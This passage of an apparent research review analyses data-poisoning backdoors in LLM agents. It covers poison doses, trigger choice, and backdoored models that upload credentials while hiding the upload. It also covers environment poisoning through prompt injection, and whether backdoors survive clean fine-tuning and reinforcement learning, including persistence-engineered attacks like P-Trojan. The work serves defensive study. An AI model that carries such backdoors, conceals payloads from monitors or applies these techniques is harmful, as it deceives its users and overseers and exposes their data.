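The attack's success rate jumps most sharply for the retail agent. Forty poisoned traces had no effect, and 100 worked almost every time. The 1.02% success rate between those amounts represents three or four trials at most, because the test consisted of 115 tasks run three times each. Web browsing also had a threshold, with 225 the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect and about twice as many giving near-certain success. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that success rose fairly steadily from as few as five traces.

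Random variation between training runs probably makes some thresholds look sharper than they are. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models near the threshold on the same numbers of examples, changing only the random seed. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single series of runs at 40, 80 and 100 traces therefore can't locate a threshold very precisely, and training loss alone doesn't show whether a model has crossed it.

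#### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

The best-supported explanation for the spread is the choice of test, because Syros and colleagues varied the test while keeping the weights fixed. At the lower poison rate, their models carried out the payload in at least 85.9% of trials on held-out tasks from the training collection, but in only 32.7% to 63.4% of trials in five code repositories from outside it. The models had clearly learned the link between trigger and payload but applied it unevenly. With one payload, the smaller model succeeded in all 20 trials in one repository and in none of 20 in another. These results exclude trials in which the agent never encountered the trigger, so a missing trigger doesn't explain the failures.

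Doubling the poisoned data raised success in the unfamiliar repositories to between 84.1% and 94.8%, while success on familiar tasks hardly changed. This suggests that the extra examples mostly taught the models to recognise the trigger in new surroundings. The lower thresholds in the table may therefore understate how much poisoned data an attacker needs when the surroundings are unfamiliar. Boisvert and colleagues tested their retail agent on new tasks from the same shop, and Pallakonda and colleagues used held-out requests from the same generator, so neither test was as different from the training data as the five repositories were.

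This does not explain why 100 traces were enough in one study but several hundred were too few in the other, since both tests were familiar.

#### Triggers, model size and task length

How much poisoned data a backdoor needs can depend heavily on the kind of trigger. Boisvert and colleagues compared two triggers of about 100 tokens on web pages, one written in ordinary language and the other a random-looking string. When poisoned examples equalled 5% of the clean ones, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the ordinary text and 8.4% with the random string. Raising the rate to 25% increased the random string's attack success to 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. They suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack natural linguistic patterns. Lengthening the ordinary text to 500 tokens lowered attack success to 90.9% at the 5% rate and made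 no difference at 25%.

Pallakonda and colleagues' trigger may also have been hard to learn because their triggered and untriggered prompts differ by only a digit or two in a date, which is a small difference in a long context. This is a guess, since they didn't compare the trigger with others.

The evidence is mixed on whether a trigger works better in the user's request or in the agent's environment. Yang and colleagues found that triggers in requests succeeded more often than triggers in search results, and the gap was already present with five poisoned traces, at 37% and 17%. In *BadAgent*, the operating-system agent had its trigger in the request, while the other two agents had theirs in the environment. With AdaLoRA at the lowest dose of poisoned data, the attack on the operating-system agent was the least successful by a wide margin. The three agents also had different tasks and payloads,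 so neither study settles the question for agents in general.

Larger models do not need more poisoned data. With 200 poisoned traces, Boisvert and colleagues reached 47.04% in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between their 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. If very small models do learn such a rule more slowly, size might explain part of the remaining discrepancy between Pallakonda and colleagues, who ran their whole dose experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model, and Boisvert and colleagues, who found their low threshold with a 7-billion-parameter one. The training method might explain more of it. Boisvert and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter, and *BadAgent*'s two adapter methods gave very different results on identical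 data.

Syros and colleagues emphasise task length more. They argue that a backdoor in a coding agent, which may take dozens of steps, has to coexist with a wider range of ordinary behaviours than one in a chatbot. That is plausible, but none of these studies lengthened the task while keeping the trigger, model and payload the same. The web-browsing examples are only one step long and still needed at least 225 poisoned copies.

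#### Counts and shares

The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their percentage of the training data, which is how developers often think about contamination. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that produce text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more data, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents the attack failed.

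Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and mixed in 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the number of harmless ones made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For every poisoned request, they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The resulting models mostly kept refusing harmful requests without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled it.

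Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another text backdoor. The threshold barely changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and the model from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor worked with both common and rare single-word triggers, so rarity alone doesn't seem to explain why Boisvert and colleagues' long random strings were so hard to learn. Each poisoned response was a single word of agreement, with no harmful content. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the Llama models gave that word and then often answered the request, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after the word.

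The loss equation gives some intuition for why dilution fails. The number of clean examples, $n_c$, multiplies only the term for contexts without the trigger. Adding a hundred thousand clean examples therefore gives the model more evidence about how to behave without the trigger, but no direct evidence about how to behave with it. A real network uses the same weights in both cases, so clean data can still interfere with the backdoor, but it doesn't contradict the attacker's rule. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor depends on how many successive training updates include poisoned data. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch (the set of examples used for one update), the model needed more of them in total.

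Souly and colleagues left open whether agents follow the same pattern, and whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. *SilentCall* answers the first question for one model and one payload. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never reached 90% attack success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples and showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. However, they varied the amount of benign data only about fourfold, a far narrower range than Souly and colleagues covered. Boisvert and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the count and share of poisoned examples changed together, and their thresholds can't separate the two effects.

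"Near-constant" also means only that the number of poisoned examples a given attack requires stays roughly the same as datasets and models grow. The number differs a great deal between attacks, from about 50 for a word of agreement to about 1,000 for a hidden upload tied to a date, so a developer can't treat any of these numbers as a safe limit. They do suggest that a supplier who contributes a thousand bad traces remains a threat after the developer has bought ten times as much clean data from others.

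### Reasoning about the trigger

Many current agents write out reasoning before they act, so an attacker has to decide what reasoning to put in the poisoned traces. Syros and colleagues inserted a passage before the call stating that the trigger is present and that the model will produce the payload, and a remark after the call stating that it has done so. They then trained the models again without these passages, using the same payload and the higher poison rate.

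| Attack success | 4B model, familiar | 4B model, unfamiliar | 9B model, familiar | 9B model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning about the trigger | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Without it | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% |

Without the reasoning, the backdoor almost disappeared in unfamiliar repositories. The larger model still acted on the trigger in most familiar tasks, so the behavior it had learned apparently depended on how closely a task resembled the training data.

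One plausible explanation is that the written reasoning splits a hard problem into two easier ones. The model first spots the trigger in a long tool result and writes a standard sentence about it. That sentence looks the same in every repository, and the model then produces the payload after it. Without the sentence, the model has to go directly from an unfamiliar file listing to a shell command. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also removed the remarks about the trigger and the payload together, so it can't show which mattered more.

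In these particular agents, the reasoning that made the backdoor reliable also reveals it, so a person or program that reads the reasoning before the harness runs the call could stop the attack without knowing the trigger in advance.

Suspicious reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but clean-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is safe. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues used models that reason before acting. They gave the models no examples of reasoning about the trigger, and attack success was still above 99%. Explicit reasoning about the trigger is therefore not a general requirement, although their test requests resembled the training data, so the result doesn't contradict the collapse that Syros and colleagues saw in unfamiliar repositories. Syros and colleagues also cite work by Severi and colleagues, who used a staged training method to produce a model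 that gives attacker-chosen outputs while its written reasoning appears harmless.

### Environment poisoning

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker writes the poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues also tested an indirect attack, in which a prompt injection on a web page or in a tool's output causes the developer's teacher model to take a harmful action while it collects traces. Fine-tuning on those traces then teaches the cheaper student model to respond to the injected text with the same action. The injection has to work on the teacher only during collection, and only often enough to produce the number of poisoned examples the attack needs.

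Boisvert and colleagues built two versions. For the retail agent, they added a tool that appeared to log activity for compliance purposes and whose output contained the injection. About 4,000 collected traces included 200 poisoned ones, or 5%. For the web agent, they hid the injection in page elements that human visitors can't see. There the developer's pipeline had two checks of its own. One model worked out what goal each recorded sequence of steps appeared to serve, and another scored whether the steps made sense for that goal. The final set of about 54,000 examples still contained 1,242 poisoned ones, or 2.3%. Both totals are well above the doses that had worked when the researchers poisoned the data directly. (Whether dedicated safety filters would have caught the examples is a separate question.)

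#### Is this only prompt injection?

Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could obey the trigger in these experiments without having a backdoor. The trigger at test time is the injection text, which contains explicit instructions for the agent, and many agents are vulnerable to prompt injection.

To find out, they measured how often the student fell for the same injection without the poisoned fine-tuning.

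| Attack success | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces |
|---|---|---|
| Retail agent | 17% | 100% |
| Web agent | 41% | 91.65% |

The increase comes from training, since the injected text was the same in both columns and the weights were different. It would also persist in any later deployment of the student where that text appears.

One weakness of the comparison is that the attacker wrote the injection to mislead the teacher, while the paper gives these rates for the student, a different and smaller model. A low starting rate for the student is therefore weak evidence of how easily the injection fooled the teacher.

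Fine-tuning also made the student a more capable agent. The web model's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 0.6% to 16.27%, and the retail model's rose from 22.61% to 43.77%. Some of the increase in attack success could therefore reflect better tool use, since a model that can barely operate a browser may be unable to carry out an injected instruction. A student fine-tuned on clean traces from the same teacher would be a fairer baseline, because it would have gained the skills without the poisoned data.

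Even with a fair baseline, this result wouldn't show a backdoor in the strict sense, because the experiment used the full injected instructions as the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues' formal description of the attack separates the trigger from the instructions. In principle, a student could learn to act on a harmless-looking trigger that had always accompanied the instructions during collection, but the experiment didn't test this. Boisvert and colleagues conclude only that environment poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. A test on pages that contain the trigger but no instructions would show whether it can also teach the model to respond to the trigger alone.

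## Whether the backdoor survives further fine-tuning on clean data

Developers who adapt a downloaded model to their own tasks usually begin with clean fine-tuning, which is further supervised fine-tuning on data with no poisoned examples. Any removal of a backdoor at this stage is unintended. In tests on tool-using agents, clean fine-tuning sometimes had no measurable effect on attack success and at most reduced it from 100% to 7%.

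### The argument for persistence

There is a simple argument that clean fine-tuning should leave a backdoor in place:

1. The clean data does not contain the trigger.
2. Fine-tuning puts direct pressure only on behaviour in contexts like those in the data, so it puts little on what the model does after the trigger.
3. Behaviour under little direct pressure stays roughly as it was.
4. Therefore, the payload still follows the trigger after clean fine-tuning.

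Clean data is most likely to lack the trigger when the trigger is a rare string. If the trigger is a city name and some of the developer's traces involve customers in that city, those traces train the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. A date trigger has a similar weakness, because traces collected after the date may contain it.

The claim about direct pressure follows from the training objective, which sums log-probabilities only over the examples in the dataset. The disagreement is mostly about whether behaviour stays the same when no example covers it.

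### A toy model of the two branches

A model with two numbers shows how the argument works. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for an even chance and positive for anything likelier. As before, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the payload's probabilities without and with the trigger, and suppose that:

$$\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = a, \qquad \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = a + b$$

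Here $a$ is the model's general tendency to produce the payload, and $b$ is how much the trigger adds to it. With $a = -7$ and $b = 12$, the model produces the payload with a probability of 99.3% when the trigger is present and 0.09% when it is absent.

Clean examples never contain the trigger, so in this model they can only change $a$. If they lower it to $-9$, the probability of the payload falls to 0.01% without the trigger, but only to 95.3% with it. The backdoor works almost as well as before, and the stray payloads that might have exposed it are about seven times rarer.

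Clean training has less effect as it continues. The clean loss for this choice is $-\log(1-p_0)$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is $p_0$, which is already below 0.001 at the start and shrinks as $a$ falls. Reducing the triggered probability to one half would require $a = -12$. Starting from $-7$, plain gradient descent would need about 23 times as many steps to reach $-12$ as it needed to reach $-9$.

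### The objection from shared weights

The toy model stores $b$ separately, so training on clean data cannot change it. In a neural network, the weights that respond to the trigger also help the model read everything else, so an update that improves its handling of ordinary files can also change its response to the trigger. If $b$ fell from 12 to 5.6 while $a$ stayed at $-7$, the payload's probability after the trigger would drop from 99.3% to about 20%. Its probability without the trigger would still be 0.09%, so tests that omit the trigger could not reveal the change.

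Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put this objection into a formula. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload after the trigger, and let $L_{\text{cl}}$ be the loss on clean data. Write $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ for their gradients, the directions in weight space in which each loss rises fastest. After one small step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$, which moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the backdoor loss is approximately:

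$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the same step weakens it. The argument for persistence depends on the product being close to zero. In the toy model it is about $-0.000006$, because clean data affects only $a$, and only slightly.

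Zhan and colleagues measured how far the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor gradient in three backdoored coding models. The value was negative in all three, so the formula predicts that clean training would start to weaken these backdoors even if the clean data never contains the trigger. But the formula covers only a single small step, and both gradients change during training, so it can't predict the result of a run of thousands of steps.

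### Experiments in which the backdoor survived

*BadAgent* includes an early test of clean fine-tuning on tool-using agents. The researchers further trained backdoored versions of three models on clean traces for two tasks, operating-system commands and online shopping. They tested each model on each task twice, once with the defender training the same layers the attacker had changed and once with the defender not knowing which layers those were, for 12 comparisons in all.

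Average attack success after clean fine-tuning ranged from 94.4% to 100%, depending on the task and which layers the defender trained. The lowest result for any single model was 90%. Attack success fell in three of the 12 comparisons, rose in two and did not change in the other seven, which is about what one would expect if clean fine-tuning had no effect.

The test sets in this experiment were again small, however, with probably about 20 cases for the operating-system agent and 36 for the shopping agent, so the drop from 95% to 90% would be a single case. The defence was also weak. Each test set was 10% of the available data and the clean training set was 30%, so the defender probably had only about 60 operating-system traces and 110 shopping traces. The defender also trained only a small adapter. *BadAgent* shows that a little clean fine-tuning of this kind does not remove the backdoor,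 but a developer with thousands of traces would train much more heavily.

Boisvert and colleagues used far more clean data. In their tool-use experiment, they backdoored customer-service models with traces from a retail shop. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples and tested the models on airline tasks. Attack success stayed above 90%. It was 100% when they trained only an adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

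For web browsing, the researchers removed the poisoned examples from the attacker's dataset and trained the backdoored model on the rest. They considered this a strong defence because the clean examples showed normal behaviour in the same setting where the model had learned the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after training on thousands of these examples.

#### How far these results reach

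Boisvert and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning only on heavily poisoned models. They used about 2,000 poisoned examples for tool use, equal to 50% of the clean data, and about 11,000 for web browsing, equal to 25%. These were 20 and 25 times the amounts that had given near-certain success in their other experiments. Their results therefore don't show whether a backdoor implanted with 100 examples would last as well.

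There is some reason to doubt that the backdoors would survive further fine-tuning on clean data, because they were already less reliable outside their training setting before any such fine-tuning. With a poison rate of 5%, the 7-billion-parameter retail model produced the payload in only 82.1% of airline trials and the 3-billion-parameter model in 1.0%, both well below their rates on retail tasks.

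The clean data for tool use was also less relevant than its size suggests, because only 70 examples in each set came from the airline domain and the rest were general examples of function calling. The researchers ran each of the 25 test tasks three times. For the clean training, they used a tenth of the attacker's learning rate and made two passes through the data instead of five.

The result for the smaller tool-use model is puzzling because, elsewhere in the paper, a 3-billion-parameter model with the 50% poison rate carried out the payload in only 54.6% of airline trials before any clean fine-tuning. If the rate was above 90% after clean fine-tuning, the backdoor had become more effective. Practice with airline tools might have made the model better at completing the malicious call, but the two tests may have used different tasks.

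The web experiment has a subtler weakness. The attacker made the poisoned examples by altering copies of clean ones, so the originals were already in the first round of training. The supposed defence therefore retrained the model on data it had already seen. If the model already predicted the actions in that data well, the loss was low and the weights changed little.

### Experiments in which the backdoor faded

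Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors persisted much less in software-engineering agents. They trained three models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to upload a file of credentials when a particular comment appeared in code. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean traces of successfully completed tasks, none of which the attacker had used.

| Model | Attack success before clean fine-tuning | After |
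|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% |

Each figure comes from 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger, with the model generating its next output once per task. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the attack succeeded only 0% to 6% of the time after clean fine-tuning. The models never produced the payload in 100 matched contexts without the trigger.

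The result for the largest model warrants some caution, because implanting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who knew what score to expect would probably have rejected the model before fine-tuning it further.

These backdoors were strong before the clean training. Zhan and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength as the negative logarithm of its loss, which for a very reliable backdoor is roughly the log-odds of the payload after the trigger, or $a + b$ in the toy model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.9, which corresponds to a probability above 99.99%. If clean training could only lower $a$, it would have had to lower it by about 12 to bring that probability down to 20%, and the pressure on $a$ would have nearly vanished long before then. The comparison is rough because the strength score comes from the attacker's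 own examples, while the 20% is a share of new test contexts. Still, the simplest explanation is that clean training changed $b$, which is what we would expect if the objection is right.

#### What more clean data did

The researchers then kept training the 7-billion-parameter model. Roughly doubling the amount of training on the same 5,000 traces lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. They also continued training from a checkpoint near the end of that run. More training on the same traces left attack success at 16%, while training on 4,871 traces the model had not seen lowered it to 2%.

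This suggests that new data matters more than repetition, but the runs being compared also differed in other ways. The run on new traces was nearly four times as long as the run that stayed at 16%, and the new traces recorded failed attempts at tasks, whereas the old ones recorded successful attempts. Training on failures might weaken a backdoor by disturbing the model's behaviour more generally, and Zhan and colleagues did not show that the model stayed as capable.

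Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as erased if the original payload appears in at most 5% of triggered trials and the trigger has not become linked to a different payload. Only the model trained on new traces comes close to meeting that standard. Whether the remaining attack success matters depends on how often an agent encounters the trigger. At 7% per encounter, an agent that encountered the trigger in 30 independent tasks would have about an 89% chance of producing the payload at least once. That might be enough for an attacker who can put the trigger in a popular code repository.

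#### How much the outcome varies

Zhan and colleagues also ran the experiment with an earlier division of their data, and the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning much better. The attack success rate afterwards was 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% in the main experiment, and 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20%. With the trigger placed early, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 51%, compared with 2%.

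The backdoor's persistence seems to depend heavily on the particular traces and training run, so a single figure such as 8% is a poor guide to what another developer would get. Overlap between the attacker's and the developer's data is a less likely explanation for the difference. The earlier division allowed some overlap, but the data used to implant the backdoor shared only two complete traces, out of thousands, with the developer's clean data. That seems too few to account for such large gaps, although the two sets may also have shared tasks.

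### Why the results disagree

Model size and family don't explain why Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived while Zhan and colleagues' mostly faded, because both teams tested 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. The number of poisoned traces doesn't explain it either, at least for tool use. Zhan and colleagues prepared 2,345, slightly more than the roughly 2,000 in Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment.

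The intensity of clean training is a more likely explanation. Zhan and colleagues' simulated developer used the same peak learning rate as the attacker and made three times as many updates. Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use developer used a tenth of the attacker's learning rate, and the developer in *BadAgent* trained an adapter on probably about a hundred traces or fewer. Larger changes to the weights are more likely to disrupt the link between trigger and payload. Huang and colleagues report that some earlier research found fine-tuning alone could fail against sophisticated backdoors, while other work argued that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning could weaken them in some settings.

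Training intensity doesn't explain the web-browsing result, since Boisvert and colleagues report similar learning rates for all their web experiments. Reusing data the model has already seen may matter more. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor stopped fading when they kept training on the same traces, but by then it had already fallen to about 17%, while the web backdoor stayed at 100%. Reused data is therefore at best part of the explanation.

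None of these experiments changed only the learning rate of the clean training while keeping the backdoor, agent and data fixed. Repeating Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiment with clean training at the attacker's learning rate would test the effect directly.

Zhan and colleagues varied the backdoor itself. They made many versions of one backdoored model, which differed in backdoor strength or in how well the backdoor gradient matched the clean gradient, and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. When the gradient match was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with a better gradient match generally survived better, though not in every case. They could only approximately separate the two factors, and they used the earlier data split for these tests. The results still suggest that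 Boisvert and colleagues' heavy doses may have helped their backdoors last.

### P-Trojan: a backdoor built to last

If the match between gradients affects whether a backdoor survives, an attacker can try to improve that match before releasing the model. Cui, Han and colleagues tested this with an attack called P-Trojan in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026). The attacker chooses a trigger for which learning the payload changes the model in a direction similar to learning the ordinary task. Later users who train the model on that task then tend to reinforce the backdoor without knowing it.

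The experiments used small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a task far simpler than an agent's, which was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The payload was a fixed refusal message. After implanting the backdoor, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, which they regarded as the worst case for the attacker. They then fine-tuned it on programming and mathematics problems, mixing in some clean reviews so the model would not forget the original task.

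They compared P-Trojan with two other backdoors. The naive one used a fixed trigger made of rare tokens, and the other used a trigger chosen only to make the payload easy to learn. The table gives attack success at release, after fine-tuning on the clean reviews, and after fine-tuning on the new tasks.

| Model | Naive trigger | Easily learned trigger | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% / 70% / 10% | 100% / 91% / 15% | 100% / 100% / 99% |
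| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% / 4% / 2% | 100% / 77% / 29% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% / 17% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

The naive backdoors decayed in every model. The easily learned trigger is the more useful comparison because it worked as reliably as P-Trojan at release but still lost most of its effect. This suggests that P-Trojan lasted because of the gradient match. The evidence isn't conclusive, since two backdoors that both succeed 100% of the time can differ in underlying strength.

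In one comparison, Cui and colleagues measured the similarity between the backdoor and clean gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The naive trigger scored 0.20 and P-Trojan scored 0.60. The naive backdoor decayed despite its positive score, so a positive match at the start does not guarantee survival. Their mathematical argument puts an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. A better gradient match lowers that bound, but the bound also contains a term that grows with the square of the change in the weights. Even perfectly matched gradients therefore guarantee survival only when later training changes the weights by a small amount.

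#### Keeping old skills also keeps the backdoor

P-Trojan was less durable when the developer did not try to preserve the original task. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving clean reviews out of the second round reduced attack success from 100% to 67% and accuracy on reviews from about 88% to about 81%. Freezing part of the model during the second round preserved both the backdoor and the classification skill, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% without freezing.

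Developers usually want fine-tuning to add skills without removing old ones, but the precautions that preserve the old skills can also preserve a backdoor that was trained in a similar way.

#### Whether this carries over to agents

Sentiment classification is very different from tool use. A classifier produces one short answer to one short input, while an agent has to notice a trigger somewhere in a long context and then write a working tool call. P-Trojan also kept 100% attack success in a test where Cui and colleagues used mathematics problems as the target task, but those models did not call tools either.

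P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence did not carry over when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent. After clean fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. With 100 test contexts for each, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also used only the earlier data split, in which ordinary backdoors lasted fairly well. A different method that they designed for agents did better, so it is unsafe to assume that clean fine-tuning protects against backdoors in general because it weakens ordinary ones.

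As Kurita and colleagues' work on text classifiers had already suggested, how long a backdoor lasts is partly the attacker's choice.

### *Sleeper Agents* and what came after

Much of the recent concern about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to Huang and colleagues, the paper showed that some behaviours tied to a trigger can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke its bad behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues cite it for the hypothesis behind their experiment, that fine-tuning a backdoored base model on clean data would not remove the backdoor.

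Their results extend the finding about supervised fine-tuning from text to harmful tool calls. Zhan and colleagues' results qualify that finding, because ordinary backdoors in their agents lost most of their effect. These results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which showed only that a backdoor can survive. A developer who inherits an unknown model also needs to know how often backdoors survive, but the agent experiments so far are too few and too varied to give a reliable rate.

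*Sleeper Agents*, as cited by Huang and colleagues, reports that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. If a developer guesses at the trigger and trains the model to behave well on similar inputs, the model could produce the payload less often without the trigger but still respond to the real one. None of the clean fine-tuning experiments on agents described here tested this.

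## Whether the backdoor survives reinforcement learning and a full training pipeline

Developers often do more to a downloaded model than fine-tune it on clean examples. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that started from another company's weights and went through further pretraining, a short supervised stage and large-scale reinforcement learning. Several teams have found that backdoors remain after reinforcement learning, but what their results show depends on who ran the reinforcement learning.

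An attacker who uses reinforcement learning before releasing a model can include the trigger in the training tasks, reward the payload, track the attack success rate and publish whichever checkpoint works best. An unsuspecting developer rewards only ordinary work and picks a checkpoint by its ordinary performance. Training run by the attacker can therefore show that a backdoor is compatible with reinforcement learning, but researchers have to imitate the developer's training to find out whether it would remove the backdoor by accident.

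### Reinforcement learning by the attacker

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda and colleagues acted as the attacker. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for delivering the payload when the trigger date was present and for not mentioning the upload in its reply. Attack success rose from 98.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 99.6% after reinforcement learning, and the false-trigger rate fell from 0.9% to 0.7%. The share of triggered replies that revealed the upload fell from 0.23% to 0.16%.

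The second stage therefore added very little. The success rates at each sampling temperature are multiples of 1/89, which suggests 89 test requests, so the average gain was slightly more than one request. Developers can't infer from these results whether ordinary reinforcement learning would weaken the backdoor, because the training here rewarded it.

Syros and colleagues also took the attacker's role, but used reinforcement learning to repair the ordinary skills that poisoning had damaged. They trained the agent on coding tasks, with a program scoring whether it had solved each one. They mention adjusting the reward to protect the backdoor, but only as an option. Their training is therefore closer to what a developer might do, although the attacker still decides when to stop.

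| Model and stage | Attack success | Command-line tasks | Software issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before poisoning | – | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| 4B, after poisoning | 94.8% | 24.1% | 38.1% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| 9B, before poisoning | – | 40.9% | 54.3% |
| 9B, after poisoning | 84.1% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 36.5% | 47.3% |

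After reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better than the original on one benchmark and regained more than half of its lost performance on the other. The larger model barely recovered. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model this is true only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. Without those runs, it scored 57.8% on command-line tasks, against 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on software issues, against 59.2%. Those runs still matter in practice because they leave the user's task unfinished.

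#### What 12 or 22 steps can show

Each step used eight tasks with eight attempts at each, so the smaller model made 768 attempts in total and the larger one 1,408. These runs show that an attacker can repair a small model with little training and keep the backdoor, but they are too short to show that the backdoor would survive the far longer training that a company might give a commercial agent.

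The result for the larger model is especially hard to interpret. Its attack success hardly changed, but neither did its ordinary scores, so the training may simply have had little effect on anything. The smaller model is better evidence, because it gained 11.5 percentage points on command-line tasks and its backdoor still worked. (The increase in attack success from 94.8% to 96.2% is only about one trial in a hundred.)

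The reinforcement learning also used a different harness from the one used for the poisoned traces. Training in the same harness might have disturbed the backdoor more. Syros and colleagues conclude that training that reinforces good behaviour is not an effective defence against backdoors, but these two short runs are too little evidence for such a general claim.

### Why the reward can miss the payload

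Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the actions a model takes during training. If no training task contains the trigger, a backdoor that activates only on the trigger never produces its payload, so the reward cannot penalise it. In the toy log-odds model, training changes only the general tendency $a$ and leaves the trigger's contribution $b$ unchanged.

Reinforcement learning may not penalize the payload even when the trigger does appear. If the reward depends only on whether a bug is fixed, an agent that fixes the bug and also uploads a file of credentials gets the same reward as one that only fixes the bug.

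A payload that deletes the working folder would make the task fail and so lower the reward. But GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts in the same group, and a very reliable backdoor produces few such differences. If the payload appears in 99% of triggered attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt without it. In the other groups, all eight attempts fail in the same way and earn the same reward, so they provide no training signal against the payload.

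Because the weights are shared, any update might still damage the response to the trigger. Reinforcement learning may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning, because it trains a model on its own outputs instead of outputs from another source. Syros and colleagues cite research suggesting that models forget less when trained this way, which would preserve an old backdoor along with old skills.

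Boisvert and colleagues tested the first case, where the trigger never appears. They used GRPO to train a retail agent, backdoored at a 5% poison rate, on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training clearly improved the agent, so the backdoor's survival can't be explained by ineffective training. They attribute it to the reward, which doesn't penalize an agent that carries out the payload and still completes the task.

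### Reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning

Unlike Boisvert and colleagues, who started from a full-strength backdoor, Zhan and colleagues started from backdoors that their clean fine-tuning had already weakened. They trained the coding agents for 150 more steps of GRPO, using 1,600 software tasks.

| Model and test | Attack success before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, trigger at a random point | 8% | 7% |
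| 7B, trigger at a random point | 20% | 20% |
| 30B, trigger at a random point | 7% | 8% |
| 7B, trigger placed early | 2% | 2% |
| 30B, trigger placed early | 6% | 12% |
| 3B, earlier data split, random point | 49% | 55% |
| 7B, earlier data split, random point | 40% | 44% |
| 7B, earlier data split, trigger placed early | 51% | 70% |

Clean fine-tuning had partly removed the backdoor, but reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. In a few cases attack success went up. Each test used 100 contexts, so the increase from 6% to 12% is a difference of six contexts and could be chance. The choice of contexts can't easily explain the increase from 51% to 70%, but that result comes from a single training run.

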